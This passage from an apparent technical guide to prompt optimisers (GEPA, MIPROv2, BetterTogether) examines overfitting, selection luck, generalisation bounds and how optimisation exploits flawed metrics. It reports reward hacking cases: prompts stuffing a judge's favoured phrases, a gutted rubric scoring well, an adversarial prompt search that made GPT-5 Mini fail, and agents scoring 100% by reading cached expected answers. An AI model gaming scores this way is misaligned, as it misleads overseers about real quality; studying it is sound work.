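To test the Pareto rule, Agrawal and colleagues replaced it with simpler rules on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. The version with the Pareto rule gained 12.4 points over the seed prompt. Always revising the best candidate gained 6.1 points, and keeping the best four gained 5.1.

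#### Other uses

GEPA can also search for good solutions to a fixed list of problems, where fitting the examples is the whole purpose. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level code for an AMD chip and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware the code used. GPT-4o averaged 4.3% with up to ten rounds of correction and 30.5% with GEPA.

They then reversed the metric, so that GEPA looked for instructions that made a model fail but didn't contradict the task. It found one that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the formatting rules. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 dropped from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

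### When simpler search does as well

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, asked how much of GEPA's gain would survive without the feedback, the evolution and the Pareto rule. Chen's control is close to APE. It shows the proposer model a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores the prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The proposer model never sees a failure. On GPT-4.1 mini the two methods had the same average:

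| Task | GEPA | Simple control | GEPA's rollouts | Control's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | **65.0** | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 49.8 | **51.5** | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 49.7 | **54.7** | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 90.1 | **94.1** | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | **64.2** | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

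On Qwen3 8B, GEPA was ahead by 0.4 points. The control's prompts were much shorter, at 227 to 591 tokens compared with 984 to 2,309 for GEPA's. On PUPA, the control's prompt for one module gave a single general rule for removing personal information, while GEPA's listed exceptions drawn from particular training examples.

The tie depends partly on the choice of runs. Chen first gave the control 620 rollouts on HoVer, where it scored 45.7%, and then reported a run as long as GEPA's. With the short run, the control would have averaged 59.6%, which would still be a good result for fewer than 700 rollouts per task.

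Giving the control more rollouts didn't remove GEPA's lead on HotPotQA. With 6,120 rollouts, the control reached 63.7% on GPT-4.1 mini but fell from 61.3% to 60.3% on Qwen3 8B, where GEPA scored 63.3%. Feedback should help most on HotPotQA, because the proposer model can see which documents a search missed. Chen ran single comparisons and doesn't claim to establish a ranking.

The study also repeats much of the original GEPA experiment. GEPA gained 10.9 points over the seed prompt on GPT-4.1 mini and 11.4 on Qwen3 8B, close to the 12.2 and 9.6 that Agrawal and colleagues found. Its lead over MIPROv2 shrank to between four and five points. However, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3% on AIME-2025 with the seed prompt in Chen's experiments and 27.3% in the original ones. Some difference in the set-up caused this 20-point gap, which is larger than the gains from most of the optimisers.

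Two other papers question the Pareto rule. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) had a teacher model revise a single prompt after each round of rollouts, using feedback from that round. They report that this method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grew with stronger teachers. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) dropped the Pareto rule after finding that it made little difference. Its proposer models were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5.

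These findings can be reconciled with the six-point benefit Agrawal and colleagues measured. Their test used a small model, Qwen3 8B, both to write the prompts and to run them. A weak proposer model makes more bad edits, so it needs other prompts to fall back on, while a strong one can usually repair the prompt it has. Chang and Chen suggest much the same but call their results preliminary.

GEPA is still hard to beat. *SPLICE* (2026), which introduces a rival method, found that GEPA was the strongest published baseline on four of seven benchmarks, though on one of those four it was the version with merging. For the handbook, the company could run Chen's control first and use GEPA only if it does better on the validation set. It can also turn off GEPA's Pareto rule by setting `candidate_selection_strategy="current_best"`.

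### When weight training does better

Changing the weights can produce behaviour that a prompt search fails to find. Chang and Chen report that GRPO did better than prompt optimisation on some interactive games. In the GEPA paper itself, GRPO scored six points higher on AIME-2025, although that is a difference of about two of the test's 30 problems.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared the two approaches on an unusual task. They built simulated versions of 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and rewarded a model for strategies that scored well under the old rules. They then counted how many of the old loopholes it rediscovered. Every method had the same number of rollouts:

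| Method | Loopholes found | Strategies matching a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the weights | **61.3%** | **90.9%** |
| Many independent attempts, no feedback | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| EvoPrompt (recombining and mutating text) | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 42.8% | 79.3% |

Reinforcement learning found the most, but the best alternative, which didn't learn from its attempts, was only 7.5 points behind. Liu and colleagues also show a 25-fold gap in score between reinforcement learning and repeated prompting, but Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that this gap comes from a single example about social-media engagement. The tests didn't include GEPA, and the task rewards a variety of strategies for one situation, whereas a handbook program needs one prompt that works on new questions.

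Wahi suggests asking three things about any such comparison: what behaviour each method can produce, how efficiently its search finds that behaviour, and how much information the feedback contains. GEPA's advantage on HotPotQA may come mostly from the feedback. Weight training may be better at finding loopholes because the prompt searches missed behaviour they could have produced. None of these experiments varies one factor while holding the other two fixed, so they don't show that either approach is better in general.

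### Combining prompt and weight optimisation

A developer who can train the task model can optimise both its prompts and its weights. BetterTogether, an optimiser in DSPy, does this by running prompt and weight optimisers in turn. By default (`p -> w -> p`), it tunes the prompts, then the weights, then the prompts again. The reasoning is that a good prompt may lead the model to a useful way of breaking down the task, which training can then make more reliable. The last step fits the prompts to the changed model.

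BetterTogether scores the program after every step and returns the best version, including the original if nothing improved on it. An earlier version wins a tie. By default it uses random search over demonstrations for the prompts and BootstrapFinetune for the weights, but the developer can substitute GEPA or MIPROv2:

```python
optimizer = dspy.BetterTogether(
    metric=handbook_metric_with_feedback,
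    p=dspy.GEPA(metric=handbook_metric_with_feedback,
                reflection_lm=strong_model, auto="medium"),
    w=dspy.BootstrapFinetune(metric=handbook_metric))
```

DSPy's developers say that combining prompt optimisation with fine-tuning often beats either method alone. They cite a case study by the software company Databricks in which GEPA with fine-tuning beat both GEPA alone and fine-tuning alone. Since BetterTogether makes several passes over the data, a fair comparison would give prompt optimisation alone the same total budget.

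The company should also supply its own validation set. Otherwise BetterTogether holds out 10% of the training examples, and 24 of the 240 questions are too few to show reliably whether the training step helped. If a step fails, BetterTogether stops and returns the best program so far, so the company needs to check the `flag_compilation_error_occurred` attribute before assuming that all three steps ran.

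## Overfitting to a small set of examples

A compiled program often does worse on new questions than on the examples the optimiser used. Even with a perfect metric, this can happen in three ways:

| Failure | What it could look like in the handbook program | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The instruction contains the answers to particular training questions | The program does well on those questions but no better than before on others |
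| Selection luck | Several candidates are equally good, and the optimiser picks the one that happened to suit the validation questions | The winner's score drops on the test set |
| Shifted data | The optimiser tuned the prompts on questions from office staff, and then the company opens a warehouse | The program passes the test set, which also came from office staff, and fails in use |

Memorisation and selection luck both widen the gap between a prompt's score on the sample and its score on the population the sample came from. When the data shifts, the population changes, so a test set taken from the original 400 questions won't reveal the problem.

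### How luck picks a winner

Suppose an optimiser has produced 30 candidates, and each would answer 70% of all possible handbook questions correctly. It scores every candidate on a separate random sample of 50 questions, so each score has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.04 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best candidate should score about

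$$0.70 + 2.04 \times 0.065 = 0.83$$

If a company tests 30 candidate programs on 50 questions each, and every program has a true accuracy of 70%, the best score will be about 83% on average. The company would then expect 83% from a program that gets 70%. With 240 questions per candidate, the standard error is 3.0 points and the expected best score is about 76%. The number of candidates matters less than the number of questions. Increasing the candidates from 30 to 300, still with 50 questions each, raises the expected best score by about five points.

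In practice, optimisers usually score candidates on the same questions, which shrinks the effect. If the 50 questions happen to be easy, all 30 scores rise together and no candidate gains an advantage. Only questions that some candidates get right and others get wrong can affect the ranking. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two candidates' results on the same question, the expected best score is roughly

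$$0.70 + 2.04 \times \sqrt{1-\rho} \times \text{standard error}$$

Candidates that descend from one seed prompt tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The last column of this table assumes a correlation of 0.6:

| Validation questions | Standard error (points) | Expected best score, separate questions | Expected best score, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.4 | 89% | 82% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 83% | 78% |
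| 100 | 4.6 | 79% | 76% |
| 240 | 3.0 | 76% | 74% |

When all the candidates are equally good, this luck misleads the company but does not make the program worse. Real candidates differ in quality, so a weaker candidate can beat a better one by luck.

### What a bound can guarantee

The figures above are averages for an artificial case. A bound gives a limit that holds whatever the candidates' true quality. For one candidate and $n$ independent examples with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score misses the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $K$ candidates, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

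$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

For 30 candidates and a 5% risk, the margin is 27 points with 50 questions and 12 points with 240. It holds for all 30 candidates at once, so it also holds for the winner, but it is very conservative. To reduce the margin to three points, the company would need about 3,900 validation questions.

The formula applies only if the list of candidates was complete before anyone saw a validation score. MIPROv2 meets this condition because it generates its instructions and demonstrations from the training examples and uses validation scores only to choose among combinations. The handbook program has 2,401 combinations, so the margin on 240 questions is 15 points, however the surrogate model searches them.

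GEPA doesn't meet the condition, because it uses validation scores to pick each parent, and so the scores influence which prompts the proposer model writes next. $K$ must then count every prompt that the optimiser might have written if the scores had come out differently. Suppose a proposer model writes 30 candidates in sequence, and the only feedback is whether each one beat the best so far. The number of possible candidates roughly doubles with each step, to about a billion. The margin becomes 23 points on 240 questions and 49 points on 50. If the feedback includes exact scores on 50 questions, as it could in an OPRO-style search, the margin exceeds 100 points. Such a bound is called vacuous, because accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%.

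#### Bounds that weight prompts by how natural they are

A PAC-Bayes bound avoids counting candidates. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible prompts, fixed before the search sees the data. If $R(p)$ is the true error rate of prompt $p$ and $\hat{R}(p)$ is its error rate on the sample, a standard version for a single chosen prompt is

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(n/d)}{2n}}$$

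where $P(p)$ is the prior probability of the prompt. The term $-\ln P(p)$ does the job that $\ln K$ did before. Since the prior covers every possible prompt from the start, the guarantee holds even if the optimiser wrote the prompt in response to scores.

The difficulty is to find a prior that gives good prompts a reasonable probability. Earlier researchers used a language model's probability for the text of the prompt and got useful bounds with thousands of examples. In October 2025, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, got bounds below 100% with 150 to 300 examples of possible hate speech. They first gave the language model a short introduction saying that the next text was a prompt for detecting hate speech, which made sensible prompts far more probable. They then ran a ProTeGi-style optimiser that minimised the bound instead of the error rate. These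 are three of their results with that prior:

| Prompt | $-\ln P(p)$ | Test error | Bound on the error | Bound if all had the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" (tuned for the bound) | 17.4 | 11.2% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" (handwritten) | 26.9 | 14.5% | 149.7% | 64.4% |
| A 30-word definition of hate speech (tuned for accuracy) | 83.3 | 14.1% | 163.0% | 95.3% |

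The best bound puts the error rate below 46.8% with 90% confidence, when the measured rate was 11.2%. Madras and colleagues accept that this is too loose to be useful by itself. A fresh test set gives a tighter bound. For one finished program and 100 test questions, the earlier formula with $K = 1$ gives a margin of 14 points at 5% risk.

The bound gives a reason to prefer short, ordinary prompts, because it penalises improbable text. The prompt tuned for the bound also had a lower test error than the one tuned for accuracy, though the confidence intervals overlap and this was a single task. The bound doesn't help with long prompts such as Chen's GEPA prompts, which had at least 984 tokens. Even if the language model gave every token a 37% probability, the standard formula would add more than 140 percentage points to the error rate on 240 questions.

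### Small validation sets in practice

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a validation gain carries over to new topics. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The metric scores a wrong answer zero. For a correct answer, it averages scores for whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims, and whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models do most of the judging.

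GEPA tuned the agent's two prompts with 24 training questions and 24 validation questions. The test set had 500 questions on 254 topics, and no topic appeared in more than one set. Lumer and colleagues ran the whole optimisation three times with different random seeds:

| Run | Gain on 24 validation questions | Gain on 500 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
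| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

In the first run, the test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. The optimisation therefore worked, but the gain on the validation set was 2.6 times as large as the gain on the test set.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to selection luck on a small validation set with a noisy judge. The design supports the part about selection, because the training and validation sets had no topics in common, so answers copied from the training questions could hardly have raised the validation score. The size of the difference also fits this explanation. Judging by how much individual test questions changed, the standard error of a gain on 24 questions is about 0.065, so the first run's excess of 0.123 is just under two standard errors, and GEPA had picked the best of six rewrites.

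The evidence for judge noise as a cause is weaker. In a separate experiment with two runs per setting, the judge scored every answer three times and GEPA used the combined result. Validation gain exceeded test gain by 0.049, compared with 0.043 for a single judgement. If judge noise were the main cause, averaging should have reduced this gap. The choice of validation questions and the variation in the agent's own reports may matter more. Nobody reran the study with a larger validation set, which would be the direct test.

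#### Two prompts that tied

A small validation set can also fail to separate a good candidate from a bad one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, called the sceptic, the advocate and the domain expert, to judge whether a claim follows from the evidence. A GEPA-style search rewrote their prompts. Two of the resulting versions tied on the 24 development examples:

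| Version | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 62.5% (15 correct) | 53.3% (64 correct) |
| Rewritten sceptic | 66.7% (16 correct) | 59.2% (71 correct) |
| Rewritten domain expert | 66.7% (16 correct) | 50.8% (61 correct) |

The rewritten versions ended 8.3 points apart on the held-out examples. Ji describes this as overfitting that the development set had hidden. But the score for the original, unoptimised prompts also fell, by 9.2 points, while the rewritten sceptic's score fell by only 7.5. The held-out examples were apparently harder for every version, so comparing each version with the original prompts on the same data is a better measure of overfitting than the raw drop.

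By that comparison, the rewritten domain expert lost three questions out of 120, or 2.5 points, which is within the 3.3 points by which the original prompts varied when Ji ran them again. The rewritten sceptic gained seven questions. That gain would not be statistically significant after a correction for the seven alternatives in the comparison, although the rewritten sceptic also gained five points on a second set of 120 questions. The tie shows at most that 24 examples were too few to rank the candidates, which is expected when each score has a standard error of about ten points.

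#### A search with almost no gap

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) describes a medical task in which agreement between prompts did not drop on fresh data. Murin used three differently worded prompts to extract the same information from hospital discharge summaries, including 17 items to be marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". One prompt's answers kept differing from those of the other two, so a model rewrote it in two rounds on 150 notes. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin then ran all three prompts once on 150 fresh notes. Median agreement was 0.70 on both sets, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

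This search had little chance of selecting a prompt that scored well by luck, because it revised one prompt twice and accepted a rewrite if the output format remained valid, rather than choosing the highest scorer from a pool. The median also includes comparisons between the two prompts that the search did not change. Three prompts can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement does not measure accuracy. The result shows that tuning on 150 examples need not produce a large gap, but it provides little evidence about optimisers that compare dozens of candidates.

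### Memorised answers

Lumer and colleagues also read the prompts that GEPA had written. In the winning version, 52% of the words in one prompt and 39% in the other were in sections such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which paired training questions with their answers and source addresses. This was predictable, because GEPA asks the proposer model to copy specific facts from the examples. The same request helped on the bank-message task because the category names applied to every new message, but an answer about one company's product helps only if somebody asks about that product again.

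To find out whether the copied answers raised the score, the researchers ran the seed prompts and the winning prompts on several sets of questions:

| Questions | Number | Gain over the seed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New topics (the main test set) | 500 | 0.079 |
| The training questions themselves | 24 | 0.090 |
| New questions on topics with copied answers | 48 | 0.071 |
| New questions on the other training topics | 48 | 0.154 |

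They conclude that the copied material did not add to the gain, because the gain on the training questions was about the same as on new topics. But there were only 24 questions, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to above 0.2, which makes the comparison less decisive. Both sets of prompts also produced correct answers to 22 of the 24 questions (92%), so the copied answers could have corrected only the two that the seed prompts got wrong. Memorisation might help more on a task where the seed prompt usually fails.

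Removing the copied answers may still lower the score. On 100 test questions, a version of the prompt with only the general rules gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. The rules were for the agent to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports it and cite only pages in the collection. With so few questions, neither the 0.047 gain nor the extra 0.036 from the rest of the prompt is statistically reliable.

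A handbook program is more prone to memorisation than a news agent, because employees keep asking about the same few policies. If GEPA copies the holiday allowance into the prompt, the program will answer holiday questions correctly on the validation and test sets. But it may keep giving the old number after the company changes the allowance, even when the search returns the new rule. Lumer and colleagues expect copied answers to be a greater hazard in narrow domains, and suggest regularly testing the program on fresh questions and reading the prompt.

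#### A large fall with an uncertain cause

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much worse result for GEPA on hard arithmetic problems for GPT-4o mini, with 30 problems for training and 50 for testing. Over five random seeds, the seed prompt averaged 62.4% on the test problems and GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%. A fixed prompt with advice on solving maths problems scored 70.0%, and MAGE, the paper's extension of GEPA, scored 46.4%.

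Singh attributes the fall to overfitting and says that a few similar failures among the 30 examples pushed the optimiser towards a narrow strategy. The training scores don't fit this explanation well. In the one run with published figures, GEPA's training accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, or from 10 correct answers to 12. A prompt that had memorised its training examples should score far higher on them.

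A fault in the output format could explain the low accuracy on both sets. The new prompts may have made the model present its answers in a way that the scorer rejected, even when the arithmetic was correct. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately caused a larger fall this way by making GPT-5 Mini end its responses with a placeholder. Singh doesn't report checking the output format, so we can't tell from the paper whether this happened.

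The baseline is also uncertain. The seed prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems, but elsewhere the paper gives its accuracy on this model as about 33%. If the lower figure is the right comparison, GEPA's 34.0% is not a drop. Some other training scores, such as 41.7%, are impossible with 30 problems, and Singh marks them as needing verification.

The paper's other task supports the same conclusion. On a set of logic problems, also with 30 training examples, GEPA averaged 79.2%, the same as the seed prompt, so a training set of 30 doesn't inevitably lead to a collapse. The experiment used Singh's own implementation of GEPA, and all 80 of its problems were used for training or testing, leaving none for validation. The original method chooses between the seed prompt and its descendants using a validation set, and even 50 validation problems would usually expose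 a loss of 28 points.

### When the new data are different

Testing on new data of the same kind can reveal both memorisation and selection luck. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that do well on such data but fail on harder versions of the task. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. One type of puzzle asks for the order of the objects, and the other asks where each object ends up after a series of swaps. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, using the results of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 36 training examples.

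They compared TextGrad with their own method, TextReg, which adds three steps to the same kind of rewriting:

1. A model sorts each criticism into a general rule, a patch for one case or a point of style, and discards the patches and style points. It also consults a list of rules that earlier criticisms had led to, because a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, the optimiser checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
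3. If either has happened, the next rewrite includes a request to shorten or generalise the prompt, as long as this doesn't remove a correction the task needs.

For a counting task, a general rule would be to list every item before counting. A patch would be to count tomatoes as vegetables.

The results, averaged over four optimisation runs, show the trade-off:

| | Seed prompt | TextGrad | TextReg |
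|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, three objects | 91.0% | **92.2%** | 91.5% |
| Swaps, three objects | 84.5% | **89.8%** | 86.0% |
| Both types, seven objects | 42.0% | 39.8% | **47.0%** |
| Prompt length in tokens | 41 | 351 | 160 |

TextGrad's prompt scored highest on three-object puzzles, like those it was trained on, but scored below the seed prompt on seven-object puzzles. Testing only on three-object puzzles would therefore have led to choosing the prompt that did worst on the harder ones. The seven-object results also come from two different task models, so the prompts were tested on a new model as well as on harder puzzles.

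Prompt growth was only loosely connected to the fall in accuracy. TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 tokens to 246 in the first three rounds, and accuracy on the seven-object puzzles rose by one point. The fall came in the last three rounds, when the prompt grew less, from 289 tokens to 351. Another optimiser, REVOLVE, finished with a 131-token prompt, shorter than TextReg's, and scored 43.9%. Adding a plain length penalty to TextGrad also helped less than TextReg did. Fu and colleagues conclude that length and narrow rules together reduce accuracy. Their formula multiplies the number of tokens by the narrowness of the rules, but they never calculate it, because they cannot measure narrowness and have only a model's guess at whether it rose or fell.

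About two thirds of TextReg's lead over TextGrad on the five-object and seven-object puzzles came from using more model calls. TextReg made 174 calls to GPT-4o per run, while TextGrad made 84. When TextGrad generated eight rewrites per round and picked one, it made 180 calls and its average rose from 53.3% to 57.9%, compared with 60.2% for TextReg.

TextReg's lead over TextGrad was also smaller on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. It was 1.0 to 2.2 points on the harder puzzles, and both methods scored close to the maximum on some of them. The comparison didn't include GEPA, and all the models are small or old by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can improve on familiar data while getting worse on harder data, but the size of the effect on a current model is unknown.

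For the handbook, the company can make its own shifted set, for example by holding back all the questions from one department or about one chapter, and check whether the compiled program still beats the uncompiled one on those questions. A random split can't provide this check because it puts questions from every department and chapter into all three sets.

### Do demonstrations overfit more than instructions?

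DSPy's documentation warns that tuned demonstrations tend to overfit more than tuned instructions. A plausible reason is that a demonstration is usually a training example with its answer, so it brings that example's peculiarities into the prompt, whereas an instruction can state a rule that covers many cases.

The MIPRO experiments don't support the warning. On fresh test data, tuning demonstrations alone beat tuning instructions alone on six of the seven tasks. A method can overfit more and still score higher, so these results don't show which method overfit less. But they show that the gains from tuning demonstrations remained large on new examples.

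The GEPA paper supports the warning better. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2, which tunes demonstrations as well as instructions, scored below the seed prompt on three of six tasks, while GEPA, which writes only instructions, scored at or above it on all six. Agrawal and colleagues also report a smaller gap between validation and test scores for GEPA's instructions. However, GEPA used written feedback and a different search method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations. MIPROv2 also scored above the seed prompt on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini.

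DSPy's 2023 maths experiment is also inconclusive. Selecting the demonstrations added only about one point to the drop in score between the development and test sets, which is too little to distinguish from noise.

In the deep-research study, GEPA was meant to write instructions rather than demonstrations, but nearly half of the text it produced consisted of training questions with their answers. A developer who avoids demonstrations to prevent overfitting can therefore still end up with training examples in the prompt. Whether the optimiser is allowed to copy details from individual examples probably matters more than which part of the prompt it edits.

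## How optimisation exploits flaws in the metric

The handbook metric checks that each quotation appears in the handbook, but not that it supports the answer. An optimiser could exploit this by adding an instruction to quote "This handbook applies to all employees" in every answer. Every answer would then earn the 0.3 for a real quotation. If 60% of quotations were real before, the instruction would raise the average score by 0.12 while making the program less useful.

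More examples would not prevent this, because the same function scores the test questions and the irrelevant quotation passes there too. Metric gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system raises its score through a flaw in the metric without doing the task better. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the optimiser keeps whichever prompt scores highest, and exploiting a flaw is sometimes the easiest way to score high.

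### The proxy gap and Goodhart's law

In his paper comparing optimisation methods, Wahi calls the metric-to-task gap the proxy gap. It is the expected metric minus the expected task quality, on a common scale:

$$g(p) = M(p) - Q(p)$$

The gap can be large even before optimisation if the metric is too harsh or too generous. Wahi therefore suggests reporting the change in the gap from the seed prompt $p_0$, $g(p) - g(p_0)$, along with the metric and the quality. A developer can only estimate the quality, for example by having experts review a sample of outputs.

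Goodhart's law is a reason to expect the gap between the metric and quality to grow during optimisation. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, quote its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. A metric may track quality well across prompts that people wrote without thinking about the metric, but badly across prompts that an optimiser chose for their scores. The law is a warning rather than a theorem, and it doesn't predict how large the gap will become.

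### A judge that favours one phrase

In this invented example, a program reviews contracts and gives a rationale for each decision. An LLM judge passes or fails the rationale, and it has a weakness for the phrase "contrary to the governing policy". These are its pass rates:

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 95% | 30% |
| Wrong rationale | 70% | 5% |

At first, 60% of the program's rationales are correct and 20% contain the phrase, whether or not they are correct. The overall pass rate is

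$$0.2\,(0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70) + 0.8\,(0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.05) = 0.33$$

The optimiser could try to make the program more accurate, or it could tell the program to use the phrase every time. The table shows both changes and two extreme cases:

| Version | Correct | Contains the phrase | Pass rate | Proxy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 60% | 20% | 33% | −27 |
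| More accurate | 80% | 20% | 38% | −42 |
| Always uses the phrase | 60% | 100% | **85%** | +25 |
| Always correct | 100% | 20% | 43% | −57 |
| Always wrong, always uses the phrase | 0% | 100% | 70% | +70 |

Accuracy does raise the judge's pass rate, which is $0.05 + 0.25a + 0.65f$, where $a$ is the share of correct rationales and $f$ is the share containing the phrase. But a one-point increase in phrase use raises it 2.6 times as much as a one-point increase in accuracy. Phrase use is also far easier to increase, since one sentence in the prompt can take $f$ to 100%, whereas raising accuracy by 20 points might take weeks of work.

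A test set would confirm the 85% pass rate, with a standard error of 3.6 points on 100 new contracts and 0.4 points on 10,000. The larger test measures the pass rate more precisely, but the share of correct rationales is still 60%.

Checking the judge against human reviewers might not expose the problem either. With the seed prompt, the judge's verdict matches the truth on 59% of rationales. Once every rationale contains the phrase, it matches on 69%, because the judge fails fewer correct ones. But the share of wrong rationales that pass also rises, from 18% to 70%. A developer who calibrates a judge should therefore measure the pass rate for wrong rationales separately, and repeat the check on outputs from the optimised prompt.

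### Cases from Wahi's field report

In his field report, Wahi describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. Three times, an optimiser accepted a change that raised the score for a bad reason.

#### Copying the judge's vocabulary

One judge compared the program's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's, and weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every rationale with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi says the program's precision in finding defects did not change.

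This closely resembles the invented example, but the evidence is weak. Wahi gives no figure for precision. The two pass rates can't come from the same set of cases, because a single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both percentages, and the sets that used this kind of judge had fewer than 20 each. The judge may have graded only some of the rationales in each run. If so, the program may have flagged different clauses in the two runs, and more than its wording may have changed.

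Some of the new passes may also have been deserved. Wahi mentions a correct explanation that failed because it lacked a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% was probably too low. Wahi reports no human grading of the rationales before and after the change, which would be needed to show how many of the new passes were deserved. Still, if precision really stayed the same, the developers could learn nothing from the 57-point rise in the score about how well the program found defects.

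Wahi says that nothing in the record of edits pointed the optimiser to the judge's preference. But in his system, one model reads the failed cases and the judge's verdicts before another drafts the edit. If the verdicts listed missing terms as a fault, that feedback showed the optimiser how to exploit the judge. The written feedback that helps optimisers such as GEPA find real improvements quickly can reveal a judge's preferences just as fast.

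#### A default score that beat the judge

In an early prototype of Wahi's judge calibration, which used ratings from 1 to 5, one rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned ordinary prose with no ratings in it, and the evaluation code recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser promoted the prompt. A person discovered this later during an audit.

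A constant score can beat an informative judge on this metric. Suppose experts rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them correctly, but its average error is 1.0. Rating all four 3 gives an average error of only 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish better repositories from worse ones. The judge would do better than the constant score on a metric that compared rankings.

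#### Correct rules deleted to match a wrong label

The third flaw was in the reference answers. The software that turned reviewers' comments into labels looked for particular text and marked a clause as acceptable whenever that text was missing. One agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, but the software still labelled it "acceptable". The program correctly flagged the omission, and the judge marked the flag as a false alarm because it contradicted the label. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the program's prompt.

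The error was in the label, $m$, in the metric $\mu(P_p(x), m)$. The judge applied the label it was given, so a better judge would not have helped. An ordinary evaluation would have marked one correct answer wrong, but the optimiser treated that answer as a fault to repair, and the repair would have affected every later contract with the same omission.

#### Cached answers were a separate problem

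Wahi also reports that agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases by copying the expected answers from saved files. Results from earlier evaluations were still in the agents' working folders, and the agents had tools for reading them. The same agents scored 68.1% in a sealed environment without the files or the tools. Across six sets of cases, agents with access to the files scored 100% on all six, while scores without access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

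The agents read the answers while working on the test cases, and would have done so with the original prompt, so the optimiser did not cause this. The fault was in the test environment, and the remedy was to remove the files. An optimiser could make such a leak worse by favouring prompts with instructions to search the agent's folders. Wahi's checks rejected three proposed edits that included instructions to read files or run commands, but he doesn't say that any of them was aimed at saved answers.

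#### How far to trust the report

These first-hand accounts make it easy to follow how optimisation went wrong, but they don't show how often that happens. Like Wahi's judge calibration, the work relied on single runs and one family of models, and most sets had fewer than 20 cases. Outsiders can't repeat it because the systems are private. The report also contradicts itself about the gutted prompt. It says that the automatic selection promoted the prompt and a person caught it, but lists the same incident among 13 that the automatic checks stopped.

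### Prompts that are stricter than the task

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (*PrefPO*, March 2026) describe a milder problem that they call prompt hacking. Prompt hacking means adding restrictions that the criteria don't require, to make the output more likely to pass. In one example, the task requires at least 50 sentences, but the optimised prompt requires exactly 65. Others lower a 300-word limit to 200 or ban words that the task never mentioned.

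One original prompt asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed sentence. TextGrad's version is 4,002 characters long. To get the last line exactly right, it bans apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters from the whole poem, which rules out words such as "don't" and "café".

Singhal and colleagues took 148 instruction-following prompts on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimiser had 15 rounds to rewrite each prompt, with GPT-5 doing the rewriting. They compared TextGrad with their own method, PrefPO, which works as follows:

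1. The optimiser picks two prompts from a pool and runs both.
2. A model compares the outputs against the written criteria, without seeing the prompts. It picks the better output and explains its choice.
3. The optimiser uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt and adds the new version to the pool.

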